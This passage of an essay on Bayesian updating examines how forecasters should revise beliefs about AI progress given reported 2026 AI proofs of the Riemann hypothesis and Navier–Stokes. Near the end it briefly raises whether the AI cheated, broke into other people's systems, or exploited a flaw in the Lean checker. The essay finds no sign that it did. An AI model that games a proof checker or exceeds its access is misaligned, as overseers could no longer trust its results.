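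An unforeseen route to a milestone can thus justify departing from an earlier conditional credence, but the possibility of such routes is a poor reason to ignore the milestone beforehand. People can set aside some probability for routes they haven't thought of, even though they can't list them. The sceptic discussed earlier gives a proof a 60 per cent chance and expects their credence in the progress hypothesis to be 0.5 after a proof and 0.15 without one. Suppose they realise that the 0.5 covers only familiar routes, and that unfamiliar ones account for 30 per cent of the probability of a proof. If they have no idea what they would conclude from a proof by an unfamiliar route, their credence in that case could be anything from 0 to 1, and their credence today should lie between 0.27 and 0.45. To defend their original 0.2, they would have to assign more than half of the probability of a proof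 to unfamiliar routes and be certain that a proof by any of them would rule out the progress hypothesis.

### Misapplying the theorem

People who know the theorem can also apply it too broadly. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives several examples, including some mistakes Demski admits he made. He can tell that he is awake by looking around and seriously considering whether he is dreaming. He almost never thinks to do this in a dream, and he completes the test only when he is awake. It is therefore a good test, even though he can never use it to learn that he is asleep. A milestone can likewise be informative even if no possible event would show that AI cannot reach it.

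Another mistake is to judge a claim by its broad category instead of by the details of one's reasoning. Someone might doubt their own discovery, however good the evidence looks, because most people who think they have discovered a secret of the universe are wrong. Demski answers that they should use everything they know, including what distinguishes their case from the others. A sceptic makes the same mistake by dismissing an AI proof because most excitement about technology fades, as does a believer who accepts every new claim because past sceptics were wrong.

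Demski also used to think that he should ignore the arguments of anyone who had chosen their conclusion in advance. He gave this up because it would mean rejecting a valid mathematical proof if its author had only tried to prove the statement true. He now asks how good a case he would expect from someone who picks their evidence, and revises his beliefs according to whether the actual case is better or worse than that. OpenAI released the quasi-Riemann proof among 377 results, and an AI company has a strong incentive to publicise its successes. Readers should expect an impressive list from such a company, and raise their estimate only if the list is more impressive than they expected.

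His last example is people who can't explain their beliefs. They may still have good reasons, because experts often know things that they can't put into words. A mathematician may be right that a proof would mean little without being able to say why. Listeners then have to decide how far to trust the mathematician's judgement, which is easier if it has been good before.

### Rough numbers and large gaps

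People can find a large inconsistency in their beliefs without having a complete set of probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that might output 0 or 1. A person who cannot run it may have no idea which it will output, but can still see that the two probabilities must not add up to more than 1. Similarly, a sceptic may find it very hard to estimate the chance of a proof, but can easily check whether the estimate fits their other beliefs.

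People can find contradictions in their beliefs even when they express those beliefs only in words. Suppose someone thinks that a proof is more likely than not, and that after seeing it they would think the progress hypothesis more likely than not. Their credence in the hypothesis today must then be above a quarter, because half of a half is a quarter. Calling the hypothesis very unlikely would therefore contradict their other beliefs.

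Giving ranges instead of exact probabilities can excuse small inconsistencies but not large ones. Suppose the sceptic will say only that the chance of a proof is between 0.4 and 0.8, and that their credence would be between 0.4 and 0.6 after a proof and between 0.1 and 0.2 without one. The lowest credence these ranges allow today is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.22, and the highest is 0.52. A sceptic who says "about 0.2" has little to correct, since the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in their estimates, but one who says 0.05 has a real inconsistency. The argument for updating in advance is therefore strongest where the probabilities are moderate and the gap between them is wide.

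### Admitting that an earlier estimate was wrong

The theorem concerns the beliefs a person holds at one time, so it is no reason to stay close to last year's estimate. When an old estimate turns out to have been a bad guess, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to the best current one. He gives the same advice to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe and then see signs of hope.

Carlsmith suspects that when people don't change their minds, the reason is usually embarrassment, concern for status or loyalty to a group, and rarely respect for their old probabilities. He thinks people should notice when others were wrong, but should not mock them for correcting themselves. A sceptic who expects mockery has a reason to keep defending a probability of 0.2 even after doing the arithmetic.

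## How much would a machine proof of a famous conjecture show about AI in general?

A sceptic can do the arithmetic correctly and still keep a low credence in the progress hypothesis by arguing that a machine proof would show little about AI in general. Whether they are right depends on how probable the proof would be if the hypothesis were false, and people rarely state that probability.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030. They also think that, if it will, there is an 80 per cent chance that an AI will prove some named conjecture by the end of 2028. The table gives three possible values for the chance of such a proof if AI will not do most AI research by 2030, and shows what each implies.

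| Chance of a proof if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio of a proof | Credence after a proof | Credence after a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

A proof more than triples the person's credence in the first row but barely changes it in the last. The rows differ only in how far AI could get in mathematics without being able to take over AI research.

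The middle row could describe a person who gives a credence of 0.4 to AI becoming excellent at mathematics but not at AI research (narrow ability), 0.2 to its becoming excellent at both (general ability), and 0.4 to its becoming excellent at neither. The chance of a proof is again 80 per cent with narrow or general ability, and zero with neither. A proof therefore rules out the last case and raises the credence in narrow ability from 0.4 to 0.67 and in general ability from 0.2 to 0.33. The person has learned a lot about AI and mathematics, but they still think narrow ability is twice as likely as general ability, because a proof was equally probable under both.

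*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that people who see a language model do something impressive rightly conclude that it is more general than they thought, but often fail to conclude that the task also needed less general intelligence than they thought. The essay attributes this mistake to experience with people. Someone who speaks fluently about an advanced branch of mathematics can usually also apply its ideas in new settings, but the essay argues that this inference fails for language models.

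Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, has some evidence for this. It rated the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark for how much background knowledge, careful calculation and creativity they required. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more knowledge or more calculation, but the creativity rating made no difference. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, suggested a reason in an interview with Epoch. A person who is missing an intermediate result has to guess that it exists and then prove it, which takes reasoning, whereas a model that has memorised the literature already has the result. The same question can therefore test reasoning in a person and mostly knowledge in a model. Gemini 2.5 is an old model, but its successors were trained on at least as much text.

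### What the bare description leaves out

"An AI proves the conjecture" could mean that a model produced a proof from a single prompt, or that an expert guided it to one over several months. Suppose the person in the middle row thinks that an AI that proves the conjecture has a 40 per cent chance of having needed expert guidance if it has general ability, and an 80 per cent chance if it doesn't. A guided proof then has a likelihood ratio of 2 × 0.4/0.8, or 1, and leaves their credence at 0.2. An unguided proof has a ratio of 2 × 0.6/0.2, or 6, and raises their credence to 0.6.

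Before the event, they should expect two in three proofs to be guided. A guided proof would not change their credence, but their average credence across guided and unguided proofs is still 0.33.

In the announcement of the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards a promising combination of two ideas, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have found the proof without an exceptional mathematician directing it. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, may be right about this proof, but other results needed much less help. Most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised by Torres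 (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Those results are less famous than the Riemann proof, but they are better evidence that AI can do research by itself.

What a proof shows about AI in general also depends on how much searching it took. Neuroskeptic (2026) points out in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that Anthropic has not released the full logs, so outsiders don't know how many strategies failed. Lean, the proof-checking language, made it possible to discard the failures. If each of a thousand steps has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has only about one chance in 23,000. With a checker, the system can find the faulty steps and redo them. A system that makes frequent mistakes can therefore produce a flawless proof, so a system without general ability is more likely to succeed than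 we would expect if we pictured a person working with pen and paper.

People also disagree about how much of the proof is new. According to Williams, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. After the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appeared to use the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of work that connects number theory with other fields. That would fit a new connection made with existing tools. Marcus had heard of no new technique in the proof, but Alpöge says one of the two ideas he started from was new.

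Nobody can settle this yet. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Litt has proposed waiting five years and then judging an AI's solution by how many new results use its ideas. So someone who revised their beliefs because of the Riemann proof may have good reason to revise them again as mathematicians work out what it contains.

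### Chess and school mathematics

Marcus compares the Riemann proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue won by brute force, a method that did not carry over to much else, though many people wrote at the time that the victory would change the world. Anyone who had taken a win at chess as a sign of general intelligence had assumed that only general intelligence could produce a win.

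Others use the same comparison to make a different point. Alongside comparisons with earlier AI victories, De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, quote Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, calling OpenAI's solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, likewise thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. Yates and Marcus could both be right, since a machine can surpass every human at one thing and still be poor at most others.

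Chess is an imperfect precedent because engineers built Deep Blue to play chess. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, says that nobody specifically designed today's models to do mathematics, and that the ability emerged as the models became more capable. An ability that emerges this way is more likely to come with others. But Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that took people years to write. Marcus thinks mathlib has little value outside mathematics.

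A later test also showed less than people had expected. In 2022 a Google language model made a large advance on MATH, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, had bet against rapid AI progress, with MATH as one of the bet's targets. After the advance, he gave himself only about a 50 per cent chance of winning by 2026. But he brought his median date for general AI only a few years closer, because he had mainly learned that MATH was easy.

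Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a set of competition problems. When he downloaded it, he found that many questions only required putting numbers into a formula. He also noticed that the previous best score, 6.9 per cent, came from a version of GPT-2, which was already old and weak. That score was therefore little evidence of what larger models could do.

The other person in the exchange replied that Barnett should still expect general AI much sooner, and offered a second bet in which Barnett could replace MATH with a benchmark closer to what he had thought MATH measured. Barnett declined because he did not want to study another benchmark closely enough to choose one. A second bet would have tested his explanation, which may have been right.

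### Moving the standard, or learning what it measured

A person who says "it was easier than I thought" may have learned something about the test, or may simply dislike the result. Litt told Epoch AI that when an AI solves a problem, it is partly evidence that "the AI is capable" and partly evidence that "the problem is easy". He saw a strong temptation to dismiss the evidence of capability by calling the problem easy.

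Barnett could point to the content of MATH's questions and the weakness of the model that set the old record. Both facts were true before Google's result, and either would have lowered his opinion of the test if he had checked earlier. Someone who can't name such a fact, and has learned only that the AI passed, has probably changed the standard.

Litt checks his own reaction by asking whether he would be excited if a human had written the same proof. Mathematicians sometimes discount their own successes. Litt and a colleague solved a 40-year-old problem but did not publish the result in *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, because the solution turned out not to be very interesting. A critic can fairly discount an AI's proof for the same reason if they would discount a colleague's proof by as much.

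People can also check whether their reading of a proof fits how they changed their beliefs before it was found. Suppose a sceptic uses the first row of the table, and their credence falls from 0.2 to 0.05 when the deadline passes without a proof. Two years later an AI finds the proof, and the sceptic says that this was always likely, with or without general ability. If so, they should have used the last row, where the missed deadline lowers their credence only to 0.14. They have to undo most of the fall before they consider what the proof itself shows.

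It also helps if the person expressed the doubt before the result. In March 2025 Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu $750 to $250 that by 2030 AI would not be able to write *Annals*-quality number theory papers by itself. He conceded in August 2026, before the journal had accepted any such paper. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he admitted that AI had improved faster than he expected. But he also said he had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which was "definitely not true". The models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do, and their vast knowledge made up for human skills they still lacked.

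Litt already doubted the test before he lost, telling Epoch AI while the bet was still open that it was "a very poor proxy" for whether AI would surpass humans throughout mathematics. He had noticed that some colleagues write *Annals* papers far more often than he does, yet he can prove things that they can't. He conceded the bet on its original terms and changed only his view of what losing it meant.

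### Did AI solve the problems that suited it?

AI companies can try many famous problems and announce the ones they solve. Suppose there are 100 such problems, and that within a year an AI with general ability has a 30 per cent chance of solving each, while one without it has a 3 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the AI without general ability has a 95 per cent chance of solving at least one. News that AI has solved some famous problem therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05, while a solution to one particular problem chosen beforehand has a ratio of 10.

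Yudkowsky uses this difference to argue that the Riemann proof is stronger evidence than the results before it. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, he grants that people could reasonably ask whether AI had been solving the famous problems that were easier for it. He thinks this doubt no longer applies to Riemann, the problem people had most often named as a warning sign. Snider (2026) notes in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that Yudkowsky himself had named it in advance.

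The advantage is smaller if people named several problems. Aaronson's colleagues spoke of the Millennium Problems as a group, and six of them were still open at the start of 2026. With the same figures, the weaker AI has a 17 per cent chance of solving at least one of the six and the stronger AI has an 88 per cent chance, so the likelihood ratio is about 5.

Naming a problem in advance prevents cherry-picking, but the problem may still turn out to suit AI. Barnett's bet named the MATH benchmark in advance, and the benchmark was still easier than he thought. Yudkowsky's reply therefore answers the objection that the companies chose a convenient success, but it doesn't show how likely an AI without general ability was to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

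Failures on named problems would help to answer that. P versus NP, the Millennium Problem about whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI companies seem particularly keen to resolve it. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a simpler variant within hours of each other, settling a conjecture from 1979 that many experts saw as a necessary first step. A fluke is less likely because two companies succeeded at once. But if the variant happened to suit language models, it would have suited both companies' models, so the second proof adds little evidence about whether it did.

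A better test would be to choose a list of problems beforehand and report every failure. Litt recalled a paper in which OpenAI took about ten open problems from conference proceedings and solved one, which gives readers some idea of the success rate. Epoch AI has designed a benchmark of unsolved problems partly for this purpose. Litt suggested that mathematicians also state in advance how hard they think each problem is.

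The selection objection mainly affects claims about breadth, such as the claim that AI will soon outdo mathematicians on most problems. It doesn't support the claim that language models can't do deep mathematics at all, because one hard proof refutes that claim however the company chose the problem.

### Which conclusions the doubts affect

Litt's doubts also concern breadth within mathematics. He argued in the Epoch AI interview that mathematical ability has many dimensions, so an AI that solves many interesting problems may still be unable to solve others that humans can. He was waiting for signs such as a good new definition, a new technique, or a new theory. His view had shifted by September, when he wrote *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), which assumes that AI will soon be far better than humans at most or all of mathematics. He thinks AI is arguably still behind at building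 theories, asking questions and explaining, but advises mathematicians against planning around those gaps, because universities adapt much more slowly than AI improves. The unevenness he describes is a reason to doubt that AI can replace mathematicians now, but a weak reason to doubt that it will by 2030.

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, written in August before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, sorts AI's mathematical results up to then into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. None of them required an extensive new theory, which bears on whether AI can make conceptual advances. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, brought in ideas from algebraic number theory. The essay argues that a specialist in that field would probably have found a counterexample if they had looked for one,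 but had no reason to look.

If AI research depends on new theories, this would be a serious objection to the hypothesis that AI will do most of that research. But if the research is mostly combining known methods and testing the result, an AI with exactly the strengths the essay describes could do much of it. The essay also expects AI to develop the missing kind of creativity "sooner rather than later". The Riemann proof is not a counterexample, and mathematicians have yet to determine whether it is more than a very large combination of known techniques.

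Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree most directly about AI research. Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to anything testable. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is not weapons-grade but comes from a process that might enrich it further. Marcus replies that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics and difficult elsewhere, as he had predicted in 2024.

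Both tie progress to the availability of reliable tests, but they differ over how many important tasks have them. AI research has worse tests than Lean. Researchers can train a model and measure its score, but training can be slow and expensive, and a good score may reflect luck or a flaw in the benchmark. The Riemann proof should therefore count for less in forecasts of AI research than in forecasts of further mathematics, but for more than in forecasts about negotiating contracts, one of the tasks Marcus mentions. Direct measurements of how much AI is speeding up the companies' own work, such as METR's, are better evidence on the question than any theorem.

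The implications for other sciences also vary. The neuroscientist Neuroskeptic expects the advances in mathematics to help physics quickly, because getting the mathematics right is a large part of the work. Researchers in biology and the social sciences need data and are almost never held back by a lack of proofs. No program can certify data the way Lean certifies a proof.

De Toffoli and Duede object that an AI can give a correct answer without giving people a solution. They think a solution must also be intelligible, so that mathematicians learn why the theorem is true and can use the ideas elsewhere. They published this argument in September, about Navier–Stokes, so they did not invent it to dismiss the Riemann proof. They also cite the Clay Mathematics Institute, which says a proof of Navier–Stokes matters because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". In their later article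 on Riemann, they add that readers can, in principle, check an ordinary proof themselves without trusting anyone.

Their objection is strong against the claim that AI has already taken over the work of mathematicians, because that work includes making proofs understandable, but it has little force against predictions of what AI can do. If an AI found a better way to train AI systems, the method would speed up AI progress even if nobody understood it.

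However, De Toffoli and Duede also argue that a very complicated formal proof used to be good evidence of understanding, because nobody could produce one without first grasping the main ideas. They think that AI has changed this. If they are right, people who named the Riemann hypothesis as a test years ago, with a human kind of proof in mind, overestimated the likelihood ratio.

Snider agrees with Yudkowsky that the Riemann result means advanced AI is near, but denies that it should raise anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. He thinks it is lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the world by itself. He adds that Claude worked hard on the problem and, as far as anyone has reported, did not cheat or break into other people's systems to find a solution. This is modest evidence while the full logs remain unpublished.

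Snider hopes similar systems can help solve the problem of making AI safe. A commenter replied that this depends on how hard that problem is. The proof is excellent news if the problem is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. But if it is much harder, AI may already be able to speed up the development of more powerful systems while still being far from able to make them safe.

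## Did forecasters see the mathematical milestones coming?

The argument for updating in advance hardly applies to people who think a milestone is unlikely. Someone who gave an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 5 per cent chance, and would have become 60 per cent confident in a claim about AI progress on seeing one, could consistently have been only 3 per cent confident in that claim the day before. Whether people should have changed their minds earlier therefore depends on how likely the results of 2025 and 2026 looked beforehand, and on whether a careful person could have made better forecasts than the published ones.

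### Olympiad gold

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, between 2022 and 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave it 8 per cent and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as 16 per cent. Christiano had first looked up old problems and medal thresholds and had revised his guess considerably, while Yudkowsky had spent less time on the question.

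Christiano also wrote down how he would react. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution) from 25 per cent to about 40, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. His figures are consistent. With gold at 8 per cent, four contests without one should have lowered his 25 per cent to just under 24. If he had thought gold 90 per cent likely, his initial probability of transformative AI would have had to be at least 36 per cent. So he had no reason to update in advance, and if he made a mistake, it was in the 8 per cent forecast.

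Many others made the same mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

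Some estimates at the time were higher, including some in the comments under Christiano's post. A play-money market on the question stood at 58 per cent before one trader pushed it down to 40. One commenter said 30 per cent, based only on an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. The best argument came from a former contestant who had sat on the jury of a similar contest. He thought a program could already solve most geometry problems by calculation, so it would need about two more problems for a chance of gold.

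The evidence also arrived in stages. By April 2024 an AI system could solve 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist, and in July 2024 an AI reached silver-medal standard. Suppose Christiano had responded by raising his probability of gold to 50 per cent, and that silver mattered to his view of transformative AI only because it made gold more likely. His 25 per cent should then have risen to about 32 per cent, nearly half of the planned move to 40, a year before the gold medal.

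The institute's tournament also asked about three AI benchmarks, including the MATH test that Barnett had bet on. Across these and the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts gave them 24.6 per cent. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures. But faster progress in language models would make all four more likely. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3 per cent, the lowest of the individual figures. The superforecasters were badly surprised in either case, but even good forecasters should expect an event they rate at 2.3 per cent to happen occasionally.

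### Waiting for a Millennium Problem

The institute later set up a regular panel of AI forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The institute asked the panel how likely AI was to solve, or "substantially assist in solving", a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts' median for 2040 was 60 per cent. For 2030, the experts' median was 20.4 per cent and the superforecasters' was 20.5 per cent, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution less than a year after the panel answered.

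These forecasts were less wrong than they look, because the question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognised the solution. Clay waits at least two years after publication and also requires general acceptance among mathematicians. It took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Problem solved before 2026. An expert who thought there was a 40 per cent chance of a solution by the end of 2028, and a 50 per cent chance that Clay would then recognise it by 2030, would have answered 20 per cent. Nobody can tell from the medians how many experts reasoned like this.

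Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute, did read the rules. He gave 2 per cent for 2027, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. But he gave 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040, well above the medians. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced him most. Hassabis had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Problem, and press reports later suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis's estimate was serious or hype, and he wondered whether other panellists had seen it. The estimate was only a few months early, although another company found the solution.

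The forecasting site Metaculus had several questions on the subject. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asked about an AI working alone, and required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. An earlier reading of the same question on Metaculus shows how its forecast moved. The November 2025 figures appear with a question by a user called isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and one of the two Riemann forecasts appears with a question by casens (2021), *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?*

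| Date of forecast | Event | Forecasters | Median date | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AI alone solves a Millennium Problem | 14 | December 2033 | 39% |
| Mid-2025 | AI alone solves a Millennium Problem | 18 | August 2035 | 27% |
| November 2025 | AI alone solves a Millennium Problem | 20 | June 2035 | over 25% |
| November 2025 | Anyone solves the next Millennium Problem | 61 | September 2031 | over 25% |
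| Mid-2025 | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 65 | April 2044 | under 25% |
| November 2025 | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 21 | December 2059 | not given |

The two Riemann forecasts, made on the same site in the same year, give dates more than 15 years apart. The forecast date for an AI working alone moved later by almost two years in the first half of 2025, when four new forecasters would have been enough to shift it. With so few forecasters, a median date is weak evidence of what well-informed people believed. A single date also leaves out much of the uncertainty: the "2035" forecast for an AI working alone included at least a one in four chance of it happening before 2030.

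Forecasters came much closer to predicting when someone would solve another Millennium Problem than when someone would solve the Riemann hypothesis. So naming a single problem in advance guards against cherry-picking, but it also makes the milestone harder to foresee.

Some forecasts were more optimistic. In mid-2025, Manifold's play-money market *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 55 per cent chance to the years 2025 to 2029. By contrast, clearthis and Caracoa's Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, covered the period before July 2025, and 73 forecasters gave a median of 1 per cent. They were right, and anyone who repeated that forecast every six months would have had a good record until September 2026.

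### The old rate for conjectures

Before AI was useful in mathematics, the obvious way to forecast a proof was to ask how long famous conjectures usually stay open. Bergal (2020) did this for the research group AI Impacts in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, using conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The time to a resolution roughly followed an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years (117 in the fitted curve). On the fitted curve, a conjecture that has been open for 150 years has the same chance of being resolved in any given year as a new one, about 0.6 per cent.

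Bergal lists several reasons for caution. People may remember an old conjecture because somebody solved it, which would make the half-life look too short, or because it was especially hard, which would make the half-life look too long. There are also few data points for the last hundred years.

Still, the rate fits the Millennium Problems well up to 2025. With seven problems and a half-life of 117 years, about one should have been solved in the first 25 years, and one was. At the same rate, there was about an 11 per cent chance that somebody would solve at least one of the remaining six by the end of 2028, early enough for Clay to recognise the solution by 2030. The panel's 20 per cent was nearly twice as high, so the typical expert expected AI to help, but not to raise the rate tenfold.

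The old rate fits 2026 very poorly. At that rate, if the six problems were independent, the chance that two or more would be resolved in a single year was about 1 in 2,000. The 2026 results are good evidence that the old rate no longer applied, but a forecaster in 2025 could not have known this from the history of conjectures. They would have needed evidence about AI, most of which arrived between May and October 2026.

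### From May to November 2026

People had a recent reason to distrust announcements about AI and mathematics. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found the solutions in existing papers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of the problems, called the statement "a dramatic misrepresentation". The real successes up to then were mostly narrower. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), published in April, describes how mathematicians used AI to construct objects with measurable properties, such as the best arrangement of points on a grid.

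In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. Many mathematicians considered it AI's most significant result so far, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. By July, Anthropic's Claude had helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when one set of polynomials can undo another. Both conjectures were disproved by counterexample, so a forecaster could reasonably conclude that AI had become good at finding counterexamples and still doubt that it could write a long proof of a true statement.

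That position became harder to hold at the start of August, when OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model had solved ten open problems, with proofs in Lean. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes an observation that two earlier models could also prove one of the ten results once people knew what to ask for. The ability therefore existed before anybody announced it, and forecasters who relied on announcements were measuring what people had thought to try. Mowshowitz also quotes Kevin Roose, who wrote that "almost nobody is pricing in" the possibility that models would make the same kind of progress in every discipline as they were making in mathematics.

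A result about the Riemann hypothesis itself came on 10 August. An Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at a proof. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude tried 650 ideas without success. After more encouragement, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and made progress on a related question, raising the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that lie on Riemann's line from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent.

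Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was firmer, saying in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the real problem. Even a figure of 100 per cent would not have ruled out a few zeros that violate the hypothesis. The magazine said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

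A proof was announced 102 days later. Maynard may well have been right about the methods, since Alpöge traces his proof to other ideas. But a proof could still have come soon by another method. A system had found a new idea on a problem this old after a few days of encouragement from somebody who couldn't help with the mathematics. A forecaster could have raised their estimate of the chance of a proof for that reason without disagreeing with Maynard. Anthropic's article suggests that Claude, "like many of us, underestimates the rate of AI progress".

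On 8 September, OpenAI released its solution to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that two Millennium Problems had been solved, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents first settled a simpler question about fluids without friction. The company then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, where a group of about 10,000 found a solution about 88 hours after the effort began.

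Outsiders did not know the model existed, but they might have foreseen this result from the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the groundwork to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already found solutions that blow up under a badly behaved force and needed only to make the force smooth. Alpöge, who was working on these questions with Buckmaster, writes that an earlier OpenAI result immediately convinced him that Navier–Stokes would be solved, because it had handled a difficult equation correctly. He wrote this in November, when he knew the outcome, but his work on the problem suggests that he took the possibility of a solution seriously beforehand.

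The September result was only weak evidence about how near a Riemann proof was. It showed that one Millennium Problem was within reach, but human mathematicians had already worked out nearly all of a solution to that problem. OpenAI's agents had also tried the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but this was weak evidence too because they had worked on it for a few days at most.

OpenAI's mass release followed on 6 October, and accounts of its size differ. Häggström writes of 722 manuscripts that each solved an important problem, while The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) counts more than 350 findings. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reconciles the figures by reporting 722 papers on 372 problems. The figure of 377 in some later reports therefore refers to problems or results, not papers.

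The model attempted about 4,000 problems and made some progress on 372, or about 9 per cent. OpenAI described 63 per cent of those 372 as fully solved, about 6 per cent of all attempts. Within days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A forecaster who had attributed the Navier–Stokes result to 10,000 agents and a budget of millions now had to explain hundreds of results that each cost very little.

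The release also contained the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. If the two results belonged together, the full proof might be close. But the AI had just proved one without the other, so perhaps it had found the only easy part. Quanta Magazine reported that human experts had worked through the quasi-Riemann proof by 19 October, so anyone weighing these possibilities had good information a month before the full result.

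A less famous argument in the same release mattered more. Alpöge recognised it as a version of a method that the mathematician Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. His timeline begins with this argument on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions. So no forecaster could have known about this first step before October, and only a few specialists could have noticed it afterwards.

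Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November. Williams notes that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes the same day, which would have been major news on any other day. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the Riemann proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, which answers the worry that an AI might have exploited a flaw in Lean.

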